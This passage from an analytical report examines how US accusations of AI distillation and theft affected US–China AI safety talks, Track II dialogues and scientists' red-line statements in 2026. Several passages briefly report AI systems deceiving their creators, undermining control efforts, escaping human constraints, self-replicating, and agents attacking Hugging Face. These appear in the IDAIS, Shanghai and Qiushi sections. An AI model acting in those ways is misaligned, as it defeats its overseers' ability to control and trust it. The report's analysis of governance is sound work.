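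Five days later the same centre published *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The paper discusses chips at length and mentions the distillation memorandum only briefly, as one of several signs of pressure in Washington for tighter controls. It treats chip sales as the test of sincerity in the AI dialogue. It gives the US little credit for licensing Nvidia's H200, because under the rules the US government took a share of the revenue and the chips had to pass through the US for testing. China feared that someone might tamper with them on the way.

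The researchers still wanted the dialogue. They thought talking was, if anything, more valuable while comprehensive cooperation was out of reach, and that both countries had a national security interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists and criminals. Researchers at one centre thus dismissed Washington's talk of security one week and recommended joint safety guardrails the next, evidently seeing no contradiction.

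### Scholars who wrote about the talks

Other Chinese scholars wrote about the dialogue itself in the days around the May summit, about three weeks after the White House memorandum. aisafetychina summarised several of them, and none of these listed distillation among their conditions for cooperation.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, argued that the harder each country pursues security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. Cai wanted reciprocity, a place for the Global South, and a limited agenda of high-risk subjects, including cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI in nuclear command. Cai also warned that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security matters. That warning could easily apply to an American campaign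 against distillation, which affects cloud access and open-source models, but it could also apply to chip rules, visa restrictions and bans on Chinese apps. Cai did not single out any of these measures.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted to build on the 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers could join it, and China and the US could work out detailed methods for assessing the risks. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two countries would need red lines that both could accept. Sun also suggested working together on runaway AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes.

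In an essay of 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) went further in explaining why the two countries needed each other. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the US had the capacity and influence to lead other countries towards effective rules. That argument is hard to reconcile with Beijing's usual preference for the UN, and it suggests that some Chinese strategists took the danger seriously enough to accept a leading role for Washington.

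Officials were encouraging too. The People's Daily described AI safety as a shared challenge just before the summit, and China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

These sources have limits. Some of the essays were probably meant partly for Americans, and a scholar at a state university who writes on the eve of a summit has good reason to sound constructive. Both Fudan analyses also come from Cai's centre, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The sources from May were written after Anthropic and the State Department had named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but almost four months before the advisory judged that Beijing probably knew. Xiao Qian's September essay, also written before the advisory, already expressed more concern about the dispute's effect on the talks.

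### Suspicion of joint testing

The most specific Chinese worry about cooperation is about joint testing. A Chinese participant in Track II meetings, who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs, reported in May that some Chinese experts fear Americans could use joint evaluations or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) to collect intelligence on China's leading AI companies, and perhaps on sensitive industrial or government data.

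The fear has a technical basis. Inspectors may need a model's weights, code and training data to check thoroughly whether it is safe. Chinese participants would probably refuse outright to give this "white-box" access. Without it, inspectors would have to rely on the developer's promises, which are hard to verify or enforce.

The Chinese experts want to keep American engineers away from Chinese model weights, just as American officials who worry about theft want to keep Chinese engineers away from American ones. Even testing a model from the outside resembles the conduct described in the advisory, because a tester also sends many questions and records the answers. Testing requires far fewer questions, but a government that has spent a year describing such traffic as an attack may find it harder to arrange the tests.

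However, Geopolitechs attributes the lack of trust to Washington treating China as a rival, describing the competition as zero-sum and tightening its limits on hardware, so it is not clear that the theft accusations caused the Chinese suspicion. The newsletter is also a second-hand account of unnamed experts. It is still useful because its author was present and had little reason to flatter either side.

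The same author describes a Chinese theory that the US seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Bessent had said almost the opposite in May, that the US could discuss AI with China because it was ahead. Someone who holds the Chinese theory would take an invitation to safety talks as a sign that American controls were failing, even if US officials toned down their accusations of theft. That person might conclude that China should wait and keep catching up.

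The author's own experience of Track II was much better. The debates were sometimes intense, but most participants avoided politics and admitted what they could learn from the other country. The author warned that discussion became meaningless once people assumed that the other side was simply malicious. People who believe that a government knowingly tolerates theft come close to making that assumption.

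### Official interest in loss of control

Official Chinese writing about extreme AI risks did not become rarer or more dismissive after the September advisory, as would have been expected if the accusations had persuaded Beijing that AI safety was only an American weapon. On 14 September, six days after the advisory, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic. In October, Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) described an official Chinese safety framework that warned of AI development beginning to accelerate itself.

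The strongest statement came on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, ten weeks after the advisory and three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published under the byline Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected, and could even threaten human survival. It added that no country could manage such risks alone.

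*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The same post gives reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Qing Yuan also did not ask anyone to slow down. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu hoped to make its next model "fully self-training", which is close to the process the essay warned about.

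Still, the passage was deliberate. On 27 November Qiushi's website republished the part of the essay containing it as a separate article, without the later section in which Qing Yuan criticises other countries' policies.

In the full essay, published in the Party's own theory journal, Qing Yuan writes that certain countries treat too much of AI as a security matter, repeatedly impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the UN. Qing Yuan argues that this keeps reducing trust between the major powers and makes it difficult to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. This is close to the critics' argument about theft framing. But the essay never mentions distillation or theft, although it appeared two months after the most detailed accusation the US had ever made. The policy it names as damaging trust is export controls.

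The omission of the distillation accusations could be tact before a summit. Chinese writers also tend to treat the accusations and the controls as a single grievance, as Fudan did, so "treating too much as a security matter" may well include the accusations. Still, this is one of the few high-level texts that list what is stalling cooperation, and the omission fits the view that Beijing objects more to the controls than to the accusations.

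Chinese officials may be interested in AI safety without being willing to work on it with Americans. In July, Qiushi's website used the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to argue that loss of control was a real risk, then blamed the US for paying too little attention to safety. Chinese officials can sincerely worry about runaway AI and also find the issue useful against Washington, much as American companies can sincerely worry about distillation and also find it useful to raise.

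The November essay raises the possibility of human extinction, but its practical advice is surprisingly cautious. Because the major powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan would start with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, but not loss of control, and build trust through small projects before attempting anything harder. By then the two governments had already gone further by agreeing on the incident channel.

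## Whether the accusations disrupted government talks, 2024 to 2026

The public replies from Chinese ministries can't show how Chinese officials behave in a meeting, but government talks have dates, delegations and published results. Broadly, from 2024 to 2026 the two governments met rarely while Washington was fairly quiet and more often once it began accusing Chinese companies by name. If accusations of theft stopped such talks, the pattern should have been the reverse.

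### Geneva and the two-year gap

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in San Francisco the previous November. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, which also included the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the economic planning agency, according to Geopolitechs. The mismatch that Brookings described was therefore mainly about who was in charge, because Beijing chose diplomats responsible for relations with the US to lead a delegation that included agencies that regulate AI.

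Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that both governments complained. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", without giving examples. According to Geopolitechs, they probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", which at the time included chip controls and a 2023 order limiting US investment in Chinese AI. Neither complaint seems to have been about theft, although the Justice Department had charged Linwei Ding with stealing Google's secrets two months earlier.

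The meeting produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. The two governments did not agree either on where the world should settle questions about AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while the US spoke more loosely of building a global consensus. They later agreed to hold a second round, but had not done so when Biden left office.

The main result of 2024 came from the leaders. According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed at a summit in Lima that November that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries had formally agreed, at that level, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. The agreement included no inspections, but it shows that leaders can agree on a statement while their officials' talks are making no progress.

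Days after the Lima meeting, an international network of government AI safety institutes met for the first time, in San Francisco. China was not a member. Its absence is weak evidence of any effect from theft accusations, because most members were American allies and China did not launch its own counterpart, CnAISDA, until the following February. Still, the network gave Western governments' model testers a regular place to meet without Chinese colleagues, so contact between Chinese and Western testers depended more on the bilateral talks.

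Those talks did not resume until 20 September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations in February 2026, about 21 months into that gap. Some Americans had complained of theft earlier, as Vance did in Paris in 2025, but Washington's lack of interest in the talks explains the gap better. After Trump returned to office, his administration had little enthusiasm for safety talks, and its dealings with Beijing over AI mostly concerned chips and computing power.

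### Accusations and meetings in 2026

Both the accusations and the diplomacy increased in 2026. The table below lists each major American accusation or measure with the next government event on AI.

| Accusation or measure | Kind | Next government event on AI | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April: White House memorandum on industrial-scale distillation | Accusation | Mid-May: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to a government dialogue on AI | About 3 weeks |
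| 22 July: US officials accuse Moonshot, and Bessent raises the possibility of sanctions | Accusation and threat | 20 September: first AI session, in New York | About 2 months |
| 8 September: advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI | Accusation | 20 September: New York session; 23 to 25 September: state visit, with an AI dialogue and an incident channel | 12 days; 15 days |
| 19 October: sanctions on MiraclePlus and linked entities | Measure | 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 1 month |
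| Around the start of November: order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Measure | 19 November: Shenzhen | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 16 November: tighter chip restrictions | Measure | 19 November: Shenzhen, with "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, as American officials described them | 3 days |

The US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and stop buying them days before China's annual internet conference in Wuzhen, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

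The summer offers the best test of whether accusations delay talks, because the talks were planned first. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials expected to meet in September, before Xi's visit on the 24th. US officials accused Moonshot the next day, and Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions. On 7 September, Beijing said the two sides remained in contact about AI, according to China.com.cn's *中美将举行人工智能对话？* (2026). The three agencies published their advisory the day after that. The officials met on 20 September, within the period planned before the Moonshot accusation.

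The table may still understate the harm accusations do. Trump had invited Xi in May for 24 September, as CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) noted, and both leaders were expected at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen anyway. Cancelling a summit embarrasses everyone involved, so an accusation would have to be very damaging to cause it. An accusation could much more easily discourage two agencies from arranging a meeting that nobody had announced. Nobody outside those agencies would know, so a table of public events could not include it.

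### The New York session

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. The Americans had also reportedly planned to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

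Li called the talks "not bad", and the Chinese summary did not address the American proposal. Chinese officials did not at first say whether they would accept it, but they did accept it within a week. That was quick for a government that had rejected a hostile advisory less than two weeks before the session, although Chinese officials may have decided earlier and delayed the announcement until their president's visit.

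Asia Times had expected intellectual property to be near the top of the September agenda, but neither Stanciuc's account nor the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement on the talks mentions distillation. The Americans may have raised it and both sides kept quiet afterwards. Or they may have decided that, with a summit three days away, the four trade negotiators had more urgent matters to discuss.

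### What each government published

Beijing was quicker than Washington to put the May agreement in writing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the new dialogue on 19 May. The White House had published a fact sheet on the summit two days earlier but, according to Geopolitechs, had still not formally announced the dialogue. Trump and Bessent had confirmed it only in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, then added that he did want some. Washington's greater hesitation, at least in writing, is the opposite of what one would expect if the April memorandum had put Beijing off.

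The US and Chinese statements from September nearly match. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both announced a channel for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The negotiators probably agreed on a short paragraph and let each government use its own name for the technology.

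Such a short paragraph leaves out most of what would make the channel useful. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what a notification would contain. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche thinks the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond.

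Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), Beijing's list of results from the visit, puts AI seventh of eight. None of the items concerns distillation or stolen technology, so if American officials pressed the charges in their advisory during the visit, the Chinese text does not show it.

In its May fact sheet, the White House described a US–China relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". Beijing's September version, which it presents as agreed by both sides, adds "respect". A Chinese official who wanted a reason to cancel a session could call the next public accusation a failure to show that respect. On 28 September, however, the Foreign Ministry used the phrase to support the talks. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the AI dialogue integral to such a relationship and said China was willing to continue it, while insisting that the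 UN should be the main channel for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The accounts of Shenzhen differ much more. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but admitted that they "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress superintelligence. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview, he said the agreement covered any "major military operation", according to AsiaOne. The second version covers far less, since most military uses of AI, such as sorting surveillance images or planning supplies, are not major operations.

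The Chinese account mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That could include weapons, but Xi was describing what the countries should do, not what they had agreed. The same account does record a different agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The evidence for the incident channel is firmer than for the military understanding, because the channel appears in both governments' texts, while the main source for the understanding is Bessent.

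### The November round

It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date as of 17 November.

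According to The Straits Times, Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the new dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. Xinhua's account of the summit does not describe the conversation that way. On 23 November Brookings scheduled a public discussion of how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel. The announcement, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), does not mention a completed round either.

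Without a confirmed session, there is no list of participants and no way to tell whether anyone raised distillation. November should have been a better test of the accusations' effect than September, because the two governments had already held their ceremony. A working session would have shown whether the specialists who were supposed to follow it up would still talk in detail two months after the advisory. Even if the session slipped into December or later, the delay could have several causes, including the new chip rules, the scandal at Nvidia and the ordinary slowness of two governments that had not named their staff.

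### Words and export controls

Chinese officials' public complaints from meetings with Americans have mostly been about trade restrictions. In Geneva they objected to restrictions on China's AI industry. In a July video call, He Lifeng raised concerns with Bessent about "recent trade curbs", according to a Global Times headline. In New York, Greer said controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc describes these controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. There is no similar sign that He or Li asked the Americans to withdraw an accusation, though they may have done so privately.

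This suggests that Beijing leaves accusations to its spokespeople and negotiates over restrictions. That is sensible, because American agencies are unlikely to retract an advisory at a vice premier's request, but officials can delay a chip rule, narrow it or grant licences.

A rough comparison of September and November is consistent with Beijing minding chip controls more than accusations. In September, the American accusations were at their most detailed, but chip controls were not under discussion, and the two governments produced matching texts. In November, Washington had just tightened the chip rules and had published no new accusations on the scale of the advisory. The leaders still met, but the results on AI were vaguer, and Beijing did not confirm them in the same terms.

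The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the format of the meetings could explain the whole difference. Xi's September trip was a three-day state visit that officials had months to prepare, and state visits are expected to end with a list of results. In Shenzhen, the leaders met for about an hour on the sidelines of a larger conference. Beijing also seemed less interested in American chips by then. Bessent told CNBC that there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence.

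It is also hard to treat these as independent acts of one government. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies wrote the September advisory, the Commerce Department issued the chip rules, and Treasury Secretary Bessent ran the talks. After the Nvidia scandal, Bessent had to play down differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the chip restrictions. Chinese officials know how Washington works and may have decided that an NSA advisory did not show what Bessent wanted. If so, the talks survived partly because Beijing did not think the US government had a single position. Beijing might have reacted worse if Bessent had made the same accusation in the talks.

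### Why the talks went ahead

Beijing repeatedly held talks with Washington in 2026 even though Washington had accused Chinese companies of theft. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that Beijing will not talk to a government that makes such accusations. But the talks could have continued for several reasons other than Beijing's tolerance for the accusations.

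The United States apparently had not imposed the sanctions Bessent threatened in July before the September summit, so the summit did not test Triolo's prediction of retaliation. Later events tested it a little. Xi still met Trump after the United States sanctioned MiraclePlus and removed DeepSeek from federal computers. But the sanctions hit a start-up incubator and related entities, not a frontier laboratory, and DeepSeek probably lost little from the removal. Cutting Moonshot or Alibaba off from the American financial system would be a much stronger test.

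The leaders also badly wanted to get on. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Xi also had practical reasons to tolerate an insulting advisory about distillation, which was minor compared with what was at stake. After the May summit, CSIS's analysts thought Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

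Accusations did not stop the talks in 2026, when both presidents wanted a truce. That is much weaker evidence of what would happen under a US president with no personal interest in Xi's friendship, or when tariffs were already rising. The AI talks were one small part of a larger bargain, which may have protected them. In a year when relations were worse, the collapse of that bargain could just as easily end the AI talks.

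A more confident American argument is that Chinese officials agreed to talk because Washington had shown that it knew what their companies were doing and might punish them. McGuire's case for tighter controls implies something similar. The order of events in the table fits this argument, as does the contrast with 2024, when there was less public pressure over theft and the talks achieved less.

However, the details fit this argument poorly. The Americans proposed the alert system, and the Chinese took several days to accept it. If Beijing had come to ward off punishment, it would probably have offered something on distillation, such as a promise to investigate false accounts, but no such offer appears in either government's description of the September results. The May agreement also followed an easing of limits on chip sales, not only an accusation. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese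 commentators also attributed the talks to the other side's weakness, saying Washington had asked for them because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the partnerships that China had announced with 28 countries in Shanghai.

The accusations might also have helped by making it harder for domestic critics to portray American officials as soft on China. The US government named six Chinese companies in a security advisory less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the channel, which could have made the proposal easier. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and Trump's dominance of his party probably gave Bessent enough protection anyway.

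The shock of Mythos remains a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. It made US officials more anxious both to protect American models and to prevent accidents, so accusations and talks could have increased together without either causing the other.

### Whether the talks came later, or achieved less

The accusations could still have delayed the talks, limited what officials were willing to put in writing, or left the subject to officials who know little about it.

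There is little sign that the talks were delayed. The New York session took place four months after the leaders agreed to it, but officials seem to have tied it to Xi's visit, and it happened on time. The November round is the only possible exception so far.

It is harder to tell whether the accusations weakened the results. The incident channel has no public threshold for use, and the guardrails are undefined. But the Geneva talks produced even less, before distillation became a diplomatic dispute, so limited results are normal for these two governments. Trump also wanted only minimum guardrails, which would have limited the results however his agencies described Chinese companies. He had doubts about guardrails in May, was reluctant to add them in September and still opposed strong regulation in November, each time because he wanted American companies to move fast or stay ahead.

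EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list the topics Bessent expected to discuss, such as testing models before release. China may have omitted them out of caution after the advisory, since discussing testing invites questions about how a Chinese laboratory built its model. The omission might equally reflect Beijing's habit of publishing as little as possible. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that revealed nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hold back even those.

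The clearest change between 2024 and 2026 was in who led the talks. National security officials and diplomats led the Geneva meeting. In New York, the US treasury secretary and trade representative met a Chinese vice premier and trade negotiator. The Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultations, with He and Bessent leading their sides, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The ministry also promised to handle the follow-up through those consultations. Mao's refusal two weeks later to answer a simple question about dates suggests that the Foreign Ministry, which had led in 2024, was no longer in charge.

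Accusations of theft are probably not why trade negotiators took up AI safety. Reporters had named Bessent as the likely American lead before the May summit, and the trade teams were the officials who met most often and had their presidents' trust. The arrangement was still odd. After the summit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observed that the planned Board of Trade would deal with goods that neither side considered sensitive, leaving AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". By September the trade negotiators had added AI safety to their talks, but not chips.

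One advantage of the arrangement is that Bessent and He have real authority, which the Geneva delegations lacked. Their governments also have strong economic reasons to keep them talking. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told AP after the September summit that the new emphasis on working-level contact could make the relationship more durable, as ABC News reported.

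But it also puts Bessent, who threatens sanctions over distillation, in charge of the safety talks. When he asks how a Chinese laboratory tests its models, He Lifeng may wonder whether the Treasury will use the answer to support sanctions. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent praised the military understanding and, in the same interview, called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The AI talks also now depend partly on the trade truce, which the leaders extended only until 10 January 2027. If the truce broke down, the two officials leading the AI dialogue would also be leading the tariff dispute.

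## Effects on unofficial dialogues and expert statements on red lines

The trade officials who now run the government talks have many reasons besides AI to keep meeting. Unofficial dialogues lack this protection and depend on scholars, engineers and former officials, who can decline an invitation without giving a reason. If accusations of theft discourage contact, the likely signs would be fewer unofficial meetings or frontier model developers no longer attending them.

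### Three Track II channels

R. David Edelman, a technology policy researcher at MIT, has taken part in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University for seven years. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he explained that participants in unofficial (Track II) dialogues look for possible overlap between the two countries' policies, while both governments keep "total deniability". Serving officials seldom have time for this work. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide to running such meetings, advises organisers to avoid bias, or the appearance of bias, for or against either country. This gives organisers a reason to leave theft off the agenda, even if they think it is serious.

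Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began their dialogue in October 2019. The dialogue has had twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting funding.

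The dialogue's main product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. This is useful because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*), for example, means both "safety" and "security", so two people can agree to discuss it but have different topics in mind. Brookings and Tsinghua published the glossary in August 2024 and last updated it on 20 January 2026, about a month before Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. The update therefore can't show whether the accusations made such work harder.

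No 2026 round of the dialogue has been confirmed, although Edelman and Xiao Qian gave a public talk about it together at a United Nations conference in Geneva around the middle of the year. When Ryan Hass of Brookings asked Edelman in the podcast what obstacles the dialogue had faced, Edelman mentioned the two governments' distrust of each other and the changing state of the whole relationship, but not distillation. The White House had made its accusation more than two months earlier. Hass added that progress had always been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. One unproductive round after an accusation would therefore be weak evidence that the accusation had harmed the dialogue.

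At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), leading scientists meet for a few days, draft and sign a statement, and often present it to officials. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, started the series near Oxford in October 2023. Meetings followed in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025), according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

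The fifth IDAIS meeting took place on 17–19 April 2026 at the Royal Society in London, eight weeks after Anthropic's accusation. In between, on 10 March, staff of the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, met scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI. The forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, also led a delegation to see Yao at Tsinghua that month, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports. The first accusations did not interrupt contact, at least for this group.

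The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs a broader dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund. It covers chips and telecoms as well as AI. The eighth round met in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025 and ended with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Participants said that Track II was often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on these subjects. They asked both governments to:

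- promote red lines for AI safety together at the UN and elsewhere
- start official talks on AI safety, concentrating on tests that each side could run and the other could interpret
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading labs and safety experts, protected from bilateral pressures
- agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres.

The third request has become harder to meet because some leading US labs now accuse leading Chinese labs of copying them. The fourth comes closer than any of the red lines to addressing weight theft. A foreign agency copying a model's weights over a network would normally have to break into the computers that store them, so a ban on such attacks would cover much of the most serious kind of theft without mentioning theft. It would not cover distillation, or an insider who uploads files, as Linwei Ding did.

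The previous two rounds took place in October, so a 2026 round on the same schedule would have come a few weeks after the September advisory. The 2026 round's published list of delegates would be useful to compare with the 2025 list.

Location may help explain why these channels lasted. IDAIS has never met in the United States, and the National Committee's latest round was in Beijing, so a Chinese scientist who cannot get an American visa, or whose employer discourages American trips, could still attend. China Focus adds that privately funded research, unlike the climate talks, does not need a president's support. But the essay also says that few participants in these dialogues are in the circle that shapes American policy on China. Distance from government may protect the meetings from political disputes, but it also makes them easier for governments to ignore.

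### Red lines before the accusations of 2026

The best-known red lines come from the Beijing meeting. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists proposed that nobody should develop AI systems that can:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- help someone build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive their creators.

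All five red lines concern what a system can do, regardless of its origin. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon crosses the third line whether a Chinese lab trained it from scratch, distilled it from Claude or copied its weights. Experts can therefore agree on the lines even if they disagree completely about who stole what, although verification is harder to separate from that dispute.

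Six months later in Venice, the group turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those from Beijing. An international body would coordinate emergency plans and could eventually set verification standards. Governments might also make access to their markets depend on compliance.

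The Shanghai statement of July 2025 focused on deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them and had shown a tendency to do so. They asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on what AI must never do, again with an international body to help check them. They later took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter about that month's World AI Conference.

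The Chinese signatories of these statements included people from AI companies and a former senior official as well as professors. Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, signed all three. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. Tang Jie of Zhipu signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed in Shanghai.

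Z.ai and StepFun are two of the six companies that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused in September 2026. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice statement with Tang and the Shanghai statement with Zhu. The agencies say the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, so some of the alleged copying may have been under way when Bowman and Zhu signed the Shanghai statement, though neither man necessarily knew about it. Their signatures are an example of the contact between people at rival frontier companies that accusations could end.

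Two open letters followed in the autumn of 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable red lines with strong enforcement, but left the choice of lines to them. Less than a month before that deadline, the American and Chinese leaders have only the undefined "minimum guardrails" that Trump described in Shenzhen.

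The October letter was more radical. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in", as CyberScoop reported. Bengio and Hinton signed. According to Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, he and Xue Lan signed too. The prohibition would apply equally to American and Chinese companies, so the letter too left aside the question of who was copying whom.

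### What changed in London and Singapore

Chinese and Western scientists have produced at least two major joint texts since February 2026.

| Meeting | Main subject | Some of the Chinese signatories or contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, safety assurance and verification | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) |
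| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and verifiable red lines | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Singapore, May 2026 | Priorities for safety research | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Liu Dapeng (Alibaba), Xiao Yajun (Huawei) |

The London statement differs from the earlier ones in tone and subject. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in English and Chinese. The signatories warned that within a year, terrorists, criminals and even lone individuals with very few resources would be able to carry out some attacks that once required a state. They said the US and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

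The scientists proposed that governments and developers agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and perhaps delayed. The scientists also wanted each leading country to build its own capacity to test models. The text does not use the phrase "red lines" or mention the international body that the Shanghai signatories had wanted.

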